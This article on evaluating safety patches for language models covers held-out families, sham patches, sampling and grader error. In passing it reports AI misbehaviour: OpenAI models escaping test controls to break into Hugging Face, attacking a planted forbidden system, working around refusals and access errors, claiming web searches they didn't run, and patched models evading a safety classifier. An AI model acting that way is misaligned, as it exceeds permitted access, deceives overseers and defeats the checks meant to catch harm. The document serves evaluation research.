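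If each model answers each of the 200 prompts ten times, the developer can take the difference between the two models' failure shares on each prompt and average those differences. The standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.7. Treating the two models' results as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 1.7 points, because lasting differences between prompts would count as noise. Pairing the results by prompt helps more here than with a single answer per prompt, where it lowers the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.4 points.

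The grader should see the two models' answers shuffled together and unlabelled, especially if the grader worked on the patch. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that pain trials use independent assessors who don't know which treatment a patient had.

### Trained-on cases against held-out cases

Held-out flagged cases were selected in the same way as the training cases, so they regress in the same way and would also go from 100% to 18.3% with no patch. A developer who reports the fall from 100% on held-out cases accounts for memorisation but for none of the selection effect. The developer therefore needs to re-run the old model on each half separately.

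The results can then show how widely the patch works. If the old model fails on about 18% of both halves and the patched model on about 13% of both, the training has carried over to flagged cases it didn't include. If the patched model instead fails on 3% of the trained-on half and 17% of the held-out half, it has mostly learned the particular cases it was trained on.

This only works if the two halves are separate. Flagged prompts tend to come in families, because one user tries ten versions of a request, or a trick for getting round the rules spreads on a forum and people fill in different details. If the 200 flagged prompts consist of 40 families of five and the developer splits them in half at random, about 94% of the held-out prompts will have at least one prompt from the same family in the training data. The held-out score will then be close to the trained-on score, even if the model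 has only learned to handle those 40 families.

The developer can avoid this by assigning each family of related prompts entirely to training or entirely to testing. To identify families, the developer can group prompts by user and conversation, then by similarity of text, and then have someone read them and merge groups that fail for the same reason, since two prompts can share a trick without sharing many words. The developer should assign families at random, within bands of similar size and failure rate, before anyone writes the safe answers. Whoever writes those answers shouldn't see the held-out families, and the developer should also search the rest of the training mix for prompts from those families.

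How broadly to define a family is a judgement. Holding out narrow families tests whether the patch carries over to new instances of the same trick, while holding out broad ones tests whether it carries over to new tricks. The broad test is harder and usually closer to what the developer wants to know, but it makes sense to report both results.

Splitting by family also shows that the held-out prompts may provide little independent evidence. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 and each family has five prompts, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for unrelated prompts. The 100 held-out prompts then provide about as much evidence as 33 unrelated ones. The simple form of McNemar's test would overstate confidence in the result, so the developer should compute the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole families.

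Developers who don't want to give up half their training cases can divide the families into five groups and train five patches, each leaving out a different group. They can then test every flagged prompt on a model that never trained on its family, and still use all the prompts to train the released patch. Strictly, the results describe patches trained on four-fifths of the data, but these are usually close enough to the released one.

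OpenAI used a split of this kind to test GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Other models wrote the prompts, and half of those in each test came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A good score is therefore less likely to mean only that Astra learned one attacker's habits. The comparison with older models is still uneven, because the attackers were told to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower.

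### The patched model against a sham patch

Fine-tuning can change how often a model gives unsafe answers even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. A sham patch measures this effect. It starts from the same old weights as the real patch and uses fine-tuning of the same size and settings, but on data unrelated to the failure.

The design comes from medicine, where Chen and colleagues recommend that trials of pain relief compare a treated group, a group given a sham treatment and an untreated group. The untreated group shows how much pain eases without treatment, including through regression to the mean. The difference between the sham and untreated groups shows the effect of being in treatment at all, and the difference between the treated and sham groups shows what the treatment itself adds. They cite an analysis of osteoarthritis trials in which context accounted for 75%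 of the average reduction in pain.

When testing a patch, the old model serves as the untreated group. Suppose the old model fails on 18.3% of the flagged prompts, a sham patch on 20% and the real patch on 12.8%. The safe answers in the training data then lowered the failure rate by 7.2 points, while fine-tuning itself raised it by 1.7. The developer might get a better result by training more gently on the same answers.

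Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on harmless data. They used two common collections of questions and answers, in versions without any safety-related questions. They then tested 150 checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) on 440 unsafe requests. Training on either collection made both models substantially more likely to comply.

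They then fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same training questions. The rise in compliance was much smaller, and after one pass through one of the collections the model was safer than at the start. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from unfamiliar content or style in the answers, rather than from the mechanics of training. If clinicians write the safe answers for a patch, people should also write the answers for the sham. If the sham used the model's own answers, it would leave out the effect of unfamiliar writing, and readers would wrongly attribute that effect to the safety data.

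A follow-up from the same group shows that the effect can also go the other way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks and asked them 1,840 safety questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked harmful. The results for each task come from the version of the model that did best at it.

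| Model | Before fine-tuning | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True/false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Training on school maths cut Qwen 4B's harmful answers by 69%. If the training data had been 7,000 carefully written safe answers, most developers would have credited them for the drop, and re-running the old model would have supported that conclusion.

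The very high figures for multiple-choice science are probably misleading. Models trained to reply with a single letter sometimes answered dangerous requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's answers are coherent alongside any safety score. Even the direction of an effect could depend on the questions. After the maths training, Llama 8B was well below its starting point on one set of safety questions and above it on another. Harmful answers also tended to increase in the first two passes through the data and decrease later, so a sham has to run for as many passes as the patch.

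All of these models are small, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a frontier system. Results may also differ when a model is fine-tuned through its provider's service. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell, and they suspect that OpenAI had added its own safety measures. A sham patch run through the same service would show the effect of any such measures.

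There is a further reason to use a sham, which is easy to miss. Fine-tuning may leave the overall failure rate alone and change *which* prompts fail. Let *r* be the correlation between prompts' failure rates before and after a sham patch that leaves the average at 2%. In the running example, the sham-patched model fails on

2% + *r* × 16.3%

of the flagged prompts. If *r* is 1, nothing has moved and the figure is 18.3%, the same as the null re-run. If *r* is 0.9, it is 16.7%, an apparent improvement of 9% from a model that is no safer. At the extreme, a completely different model with the same 2% failure rate and unrelated weak spots would fail on only 2% of the flagged prompts and look 89% better.

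Re-running the old model can't correct for failures that move to other prompts, because the flagged set over-represents that model's own weak spots. A sham patch corrects for them to the extent that it moves failures around as much as the real patch does. Testing on a sample of ordinary traffic checks for them directly.

A developer deciding whether to release the patched model should compare it with the old one, because users get the total effect of the new weights. To decide whether to pay for another thousand safe answers, the developer needs to compare the patched model with the sham instead.

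### Several training runs of the same patch

Training also involves chance. A random seed sets things like the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. Fraser and colleagues trained every combination of model and data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four passes through one collection, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

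That case was chosen for its wide spread, so a repeat would probably show a narrower one. Part of the spread also comes from randomness in sampling the answers, since this test ran at a temperature of 0.7. Still, a developer who had trained only once with each of two recipes could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and the developer trains each of two recipes *S* times, the standard error of the difference between them is at least *s*√(2/*S*). If *s* is 2 points, that minimum is 2.8 points with one run of each recipe, which is half the patch's effect on flagged prompts in the running example, and 1.3 points with five runs of each. The same applies when comparing a patch with its sham, so both need several seeds.

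Seeds matter less when the developer is assessing one particular checkpoint for release, because the other four runs don't change how safe that checkpoint is. Those runs do show whether the next round of the same procedure is likely to work as well.

Training five times and releasing the run with the best score is reasonable, but it creates a new selection effect. If all five runs are equally safe and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the best-scoring run will look about 1.2 points safer than the average. The developer should retest the chosen run on prompts not used to choose it. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of a single model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so the patched model may need more answers per prompt than the old one.

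### What OpenAI clarified about GPT-6 Astra

An evaluator outside the company usually can't run these comparisons and depends on what the developer discloses about training. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a "honeypot" test, a trap that offers a model the chance to misbehave in a similar way. The company took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises central to the incident, and planted the answer in a second system that the model had no permission to attack.

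OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden system in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. It also said that OpenAI had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, but a reader couldn't tell how closely that training resembled the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model two days later, summarised the alignment results without addressing this point. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated the incident, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that specific misbehaviours falling from high rates to about zero suggested "whack-a-mole", with the underlying drives left in place.

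On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to training and to the incident. It built two of the tests after training, so it can't have trained Astra on them. In one, a second model refuses to approve the tested model's action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model runs into a barrier such as an access error, and the rate of working around it fell from 64% to 19%.

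Whether the honeypot cases count as kept out of training depends on how broadly a family is defined. OpenAI says it developed the test after the incident and didn't build honeypot training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident. But Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. So the cases are held out if a family means "honeypots planted around hacking exercises", and partly trained on if it means "cheating on a task". OpenAI fairly describes the result as a test of whether the learning carries over. It also cautions that zero attacks on two planted systems is limited evidence about other tasks.

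Its figures for the old model also vary. Sol's rate is 56% in the first announcement, 55.4% in the system card, which specifies maximum reasoning effort, and 48% in OpenAI's launch post. The difference hardly matters against a score of zero, but it would be larger than the effect of a patch that cut failures by a tenth.

A test created after training can still lose its independence if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI says that results from tests in which a model reasons about its own grading can be treated much like results from tests it saw in training.

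The strongest comparison in the card gets less attention than the honeypot. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both Sol and Astra write a new last turn. It didn't select the tasks for having gone wrong, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a reduction of 53%. If the tasks are independent, counts this small are compatible with a true reduction in flags of about 30% to 69%. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. The two models differ in far more than their safety training, so without a control such as a sham patch, nobody can say how much of the 53% reduction the safety training produced.

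## Sample ordinary traffic as well as past failures

If a patch moves failures to other prompts, testing only on the old model's flagged failures will miss them. Re-running the old model can't remove this bias, and neither can holding out some flagged cases, because those are also failures of the old model. To avoid it, a developer has to test on prompts chosen without regard to how the old model answered them, as OpenAI did when it compared Sol and Astra on its own coding tasks.

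### How much the flagged set favours the new model

Let *p* be the old model's failure rate on a prompt and *q* the new model's. A prompt enters the flagged set with probability *p*, and the new model then fails on it with probability *q*. By the same reasoning as for the null re-run,

new model's failure rate on the flagged set = E[*pq*] / E[*p*].

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations, *s<sub>p</sub>* and *s<sub>q</sub>*. So the failure rate is

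E[*q*] + *r* × *s<sub>p</sub>s<sub>q</sub>* / E[*p*].

In the running example, E[*p*] is 0.02 and E[*p*²] is 0.003667, so the variance of *p* is 0.003667 − 0.02² = 0.003267. If the new model has the same average failure rate and the same spread, *s<sub>p</sub>s<sub>q</sub>* is also 0.003267, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 16.3%. The new model then fails on 2% + *r* × 16.3% of the flagged prompts, which is the same formula as in the discussion of sham patches.

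With *r* = 0.5 this comes to 10.2%, while the old model fails on 18.3% when re-run. The developer sees a 45% reduction even though nothing has changed for users. Sampling more answers per prompt would not correct this error, and it would make the developer more confident in the result.

The bias also makes real improvements look larger than they are. If a patch cuts both the average failure rate and the spread by 30%, and *r* is 0.9, the new model fails on 11.7% of the flagged prompts, which looks like a 36% cut. A short fine-tune probably leaves *r* fairly close to 1, so the error may be modest. A new generation of model could fail on quite different prompts, which would make the error much larger.

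A developer can estimate *r* by sampling several answers from each model to the same random prompts. For each prompt, the developer multiplies the two models' failure shares, then averages the products across prompts. This average estimates E[*pq*] with no correction, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the variation in the other's. The two variances still need the pairs formula given earlier.

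### Collect the new model's failures too

One remedy is to treat the two models alike. The developer draws a fresh random sample of ordinary traffic, runs both models on it, collects the failures of each, and reruns both models on both collections. If the models are equally safe and *r* is 0.5, the second run gives these results.

| Prompts tested | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
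| Old model's failures | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| New model's failures | 10.2% | 18.3% |
| Both collections together | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary traffic | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Each model looks worse on its own failures, and the two biases cancel in the combined set. If the new model instead cut every failure rate by 30%, the combined set would show a 30% cut. The test is still biased when one model's failures are concentrated on a few prompts and the other's are spread thinly over many. The first model will look worse because its failures repeat more often.

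The first run on the random sample is enough to estimate how much the patch reduced the failure rate. With 10,000 fresh prompts and one answer from each model, the developer in the running example would expect about 200 failures from the old model and 140 from the new one, a 30% reduction with a 95% interval from about 15% to 43%. The prompts have to be fresh because the new model was trained on failures from the original 10,000. The combined collection is still useful as a hard test that favours neither model, and the new model's failures show what to patch next.

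The same idea applies to attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed list of jailbreaks aimed at earlier models. It also used attackers that converse with the model and change tactics based on its answers, so they can search for the weak spots of whichever model they face. Astra still did better than its predecessors against these attackers, which is stronger evidence of improvement than its score on the fixed list.

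Tests of factual accuracy have this problem too. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. One of its two measures is whether the new model repeats the reported error. A model that made just as many errors, but different ones, would do very well on it. The other measure counts any factual error, which is better, but it still uses only conversations where an earlier model went wrong.

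### A test of past failures against real traffic

The most direct evidence on how well past failures predict ordinary use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased OpenAI model on real conversations. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation only up to that message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automatic audit looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions counted the familiar kinds. After the release, the same graders scored the model's real traffic so the researchers could check their forecasts.

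The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own software. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task.

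The simulation was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The tests cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three changes of model gave 27 cases in which each method could predict whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. The simulation got 20 right and the challenging prompts 16. Among the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts 7.

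Much of the gap comes from one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts there, so the test predicted no change all three times, and the researchers counted each as a miss. Without extremism, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24 overall, and 9 and 7 out of 10 for the large changes. A hard test can't detect change when every model scores perfectly on it. This is a weakness, but a different one from favouring the newer model.

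The size of the changes is more revealing. The table shows what happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Category | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Change | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in production | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
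| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |
| Violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | none | 2.0 → 0.8 | −60% |

GPT-5.2 improved on the challenging prompts in eight of the nine categories, and in each of those eight it improved more than it did in production. Production rates for sexual content and violent wrongdoing rose.

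Regression to the mean, failures moving to other prompts, and training on similar cases could all produce this pattern. But the paper doesn't say that OpenAI trained these models on the challenging prompts or name regression as the cause. The simulation, which used randomly chosen prompts, also predicted that sexual content and violent wrongdoing would become rarer, which suggests that these three causes can't be the whole explanation.

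For sexual content, the simulation forecast 37.8 violations per 100,000 from GPT-5.2, but the production rate was 88.7. A later simulation of GPT-5.2, run for comparison with GPT-5.4, gave 100.3. Either users' requests or the simulation must have changed in between.

In the previous model change, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, results on the challenging prompts instead worsened in eight of the nine categories, while production rates rose in five and fell in four. So a set of past failures doesn't always favour the newer model. The formula above applies when one of the two tested models produced the failures in the set. If a third model produced them, the set favours whichever tested model has less in common with that third model, which could be the older one.

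Adding up the nine categories gives a rough picture of all three changes.

| Change of model | Challenging prompts | Simulated traffic | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +48% | +9% | +20% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −52% | −31% | −3% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +17% | −6% | +22% |

These totals are crude because they count every violation equally and common categories dominate them. The challenging prompts greatly exaggerated the first two changes, in opposite directions, and were close on the third. The simulation was closer on the first two but had the wrong direction for the third. Someone who judged ordinary use by the challenging prompts would have expected GPT-5.2 to halve the number of unsafe answers, but that number barely changed.

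GPT-5.4 is another case where a perfect score on challenging prompts overstated the improvement in production. It gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2, but the rate in production fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### How far to trust the simulation

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production results, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses, including that the simulation would beat a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was hard to beat. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in 8 of 11 categories.

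They also expected the simulation to predict rates better than the challenging prompts, and it did so in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt forecast after seeing the outcomes. The *p*-value was 0.006 before the correction. The challenging prompts were also at a disadvantage because the researchers converted test scores into production rates using a line fitted to the results of only three earlier models.

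The last hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The audit of real traffic found none.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. However, an audit of simulated traffic would have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

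To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, where a perfect simulation would match production. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

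An error of that size could easily hide a 30% improvement. A developer measuring a patch should therefore run both the old and new models in simulation, on the same conversations and in the same set-up. An error that affects both models in the same proportion then cancels out of the relative reduction.

Recent conversations are probably best for this. The researchers found that misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system instructions during that time. The replay method tests one answer at a time, so it can't show how users would react to a new model over a long conversation. It also misses uses that only become possible with the new model, and its rates depend on the graders' accuracy, as in any such test.

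Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to live systems, and letting an unreleased model do so could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated version of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator a copy of the code, the original conversation, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

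Evaluators outside a company rarely have its traffic, but they can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to judge a small patch.

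### How OpenAI reports the two tests

OpenAI calls the challenging prompts "Production Benchmarks" in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a trial of "representative prompts", meaning conversations broadly typical of recent traffic. OpenAI used them mainly to check that nothing had become much worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both tests. OpenAI says it built the challenging set around cases where its existing models fell short, and that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe answer to 17.8% of the challenging prompts on harassment. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's answers to representative prompts would break the harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model took effect. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, and only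 the second helps estimate how many such answers users would get.

The two tests can also show changes in opposite directions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the share of safe answers to challenging prompts about sexual content rose from 94.4% for GPT-5.5 to 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the simulation forecast a 40% increase in violations, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. On gore, Sol's share of safe answers to the challenging prompts fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, but the simulation showed no significant change.

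Neither forecast is conclusive. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so it would expect an occasional false alarm. The slight improvement on challenging prompts is also well within the variation between cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, that model scored 92.5% on sexual content, not 94.4%. But a reader who saw only the results on challenging prompts would have had no reason to look more closely at sexual content, and one who saw only the simulation would have missed the result on gore.

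The GPT-5.6 card compares one simulation with another, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts for GPT-5.5 came true. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the earlier card that it considered a fair check infeasible. Keeping the method fixed until after release would avoid this problem.

More recent cards have kept the challenging prompts. The GPT-6 Astra card also includes the simulation of internal coding tasks but, unlike the GPT-5.6 card, lists no section on simulated ChatGPT traffic. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), an October update, also includes challenging prompts. Developers who publish hard-prompt scores should put an estimate for ordinary traffic next to them, with the same earlier model as the baseline for both.

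### Why hard prompts are still needed

A random sample says very little about failures that are rare but severe. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to *n* random prompts. If its true failure rate is *R*, the probability of that result is

(1 − *R*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*nR*</sup>.

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when *nR* is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, we would see no failures less than 5% of the time, which is why 3/*n* is the usual 95% upper bound after zero failures.

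For 10,000 prompts, the bound is 0.03%. A service that answers a billion prompts a week could have no failures in a test of that size and still give 300,000 dangerous answers a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million random prompts with no failures.

The bound assumes that each answer is an independent draw from ordinary traffic. Ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts don't count as 10,000 draws. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/1,000.

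Discovering a new kind of failure takes even more evidence, because an audit may overlook a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, with at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under these assumptions, the smallest rate they could rule out with 700,000 conversations was 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases in the sample. The 3/*n* rule would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample.

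OpenAI says its simulations can, in practice, detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing and red-teaming, not a replacement.

Hard prompts make such failures common enough to count. If a model fails on 5% of 400 hard prompts, the developer has about 20 failures to study and can see whether a patch makes them rarer. But these prompts alone can't show how often the model fails in ordinary traffic.

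### Weighted sampling

A developer can get such a rate through stratified sampling. The developer sorts the traffic into groups by risk and tests a larger share of the prompts in the riskier groups. To correct for this uneven sampling, the developer weights each failure by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection. If the developer tested one prompt in 30 from a group, each failure in that group counts as 30 in the full traffic.

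This invented example involves a rare and severe failure. A classifier that needs little compute sorts a million prompts into three groups, and the developer can test 10,000 of them.

| Risk group | Prompts in traffic | Prompts tested | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 32 | 80 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
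| Low | 900,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **10,000** | | **34** | **140** |

The estimate is 140 failures per million prompts, or 0.014%. Without the weights it would be 34 in 10,000, or 0.34%, about 24 times too high. If 140 is right, a simple random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain 1.4 failures on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

To get an approximate standard error, multiply the number of failures in each group by the square of its weight, add the results and take the square root:

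√(32 × 2.5² + 2 × 30²) = 45 per million.

Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the two failures in the middle group. Now suppose the patched model fails 20 times in the high group, 3 times in the middle group and never in the low group. The raw count has fallen by 32%, from 34 to 23, but the weighted estimate is still 140 (20 × 2.5 + 3 × 30). One extra failure in the middle group offset the whole improvement in the high group. Because one failure is weak evidence, the developer should test more prompts from the middle group before drawing a conclusion.

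The low-risk group is an even bigger problem. After zero failures in 3,000 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, adding up to 900 failures per million overall. The standard error of 45 omits this possibility because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a group with no observed failures. To reduce that upper limit from 900 to 100 per million, the developer would need to test 27,000 prompts from the group without a failure.

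The precision of a weighted estimate therefore depends on how well the classifier sorts the prompts. The estimate can be precise if nearly all the dangerous prompts land in the high-risk group. If many of them look harmless to the classifier, concentrating tests on the high-risk group can give a worse estimate than a simple random sample. For rare failures, the most precise split allocates tests to each group in proportion to its size times the square root of its expected failure rate. This usually gives large, safe-looking groups more of the budget than people expect.

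The same method works on individual answers. A developer can sample from a version of the model altered to fail more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a failed answer has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in a hundred under the altered one, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, can measure rates far too low for ordinary sampling, but it may miss dangerous answers that the altered model rarely gives.

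OpenAI's simulations don't yet use weighting. Williams and colleagues propose it for estimating rare risks, but note that it wouldn't help with dangers that arise only from a new model's abilities, since past conversations may never use those abilities. They cite recent research on estimating rare risks, including work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton on the probabilities of rare outputs and by Erik Jones and colleagues on forecasting rare behaviours.

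A developer who already has a flagged set can use it as one of the groups. In the running example, the test includes all 200 flagged prompts, each with a weight of 1, and a random 2,000 of the 9,800 that passed, each with a weight of 4.9. Suppose again that the new model is no safer than the old one and that *r* is 0.5. The expected results are as follows.

| Group | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
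|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged prompts | 37 | 20 |
| 2,000 of the other prompts | 33 | 37 |
| **Weighted total for all 10,000** | **200** | **200** |

The new model's gain on the flagged prompts disappears once its extra failures elsewhere count at full weight. The weighting works because every prompt in the traffic sample had a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a test on the flagged set alone, the other 9,800 prompts have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for their absence.

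If the developer trained the patch on some of the flagged prompts, they should leave those out of the test and give the remaining flagged prompts enough extra weight to represent the whole flagged set. If a random 100 of the 200 flagged prompts were held out of training, each would count twice.

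## Check the grader before and after the patch

Weighting corrects for which prompts the developer tested, but the weighted failure count still relies on the grader's labels. So far the running example has assumed that the classifier is always right. Suppose instead that it has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the truly unsafe answers, and 98% specificity, so it passes 98% of the safe ones. With a true failure rate of 2%, it would sort 10,000 answers like this.

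| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 196 | 376 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,604 | 9,624 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 3.76% of the answers, nearly twice the true failure rate, and only 48% of its flags are correct. There are 49 safe answers for every unsafe one, so even with a specificity of 98%, the classifier produces more false flags than true ones.

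### Errors that stay the same

A developer can correct for these mistakes if they stay the same from one test to the next. Let *F* be the share of answers flagged, *R* the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Flags come from unsafe answers that the classifier catches and safe answers that it gets wrong, so

*F* = *sR* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *R*).

Solving for *R* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

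*R* = (*F* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Here that is (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models, and estimates *s* and *c* from a set of answers that people have also labelled.

Now suppose the patch actually cuts unsafe answers by 30%, from 200 to 140, and the classifier's error rates don't change. The classifier will flag 126 of the unsafe answers and 197 of the safe ones. Flags fall by only 14%, from 376 to 323, but the formula converts the 3.23% flag rate into the correct unsafe rate of 1.4%.

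### How a patch can change the verdict without changing the harm

A patch can change those error rates if it teaches the model a wording, tone or format that gets harmful content past the classifier. Reinforcement learning with the classifier as the source of reward encourages this most directly, but other methods can too. A developer might sample several new answers to each flagged prompt and fine-tune on the ones that pass. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer half the time, about 9% of the answers that pass will be unsafe, and the model will learn from them as examples of good behaviour. Having people write the safe answers avoids this, but a developer who trains five versions of the patch and releases the one with the fewest flags is still selecting for whatever the classifier misses.

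Suppose a patch leaves all 200 unsafe answers as harmful as before, but 60 of the 180 that the classifier used to catch now begin with an apology and a warning, and pass. Sensitivity has dropped to 120/200, or 60%. Flags fall from 376 to 316, which is 3.16% of answers. A developer who uses the old error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula gets

(0.0316 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88 = 1.32%,

and reports a 34% fall in harm that didn't happen. The correction has made matters worse, because the raw flags fell by only 16%.

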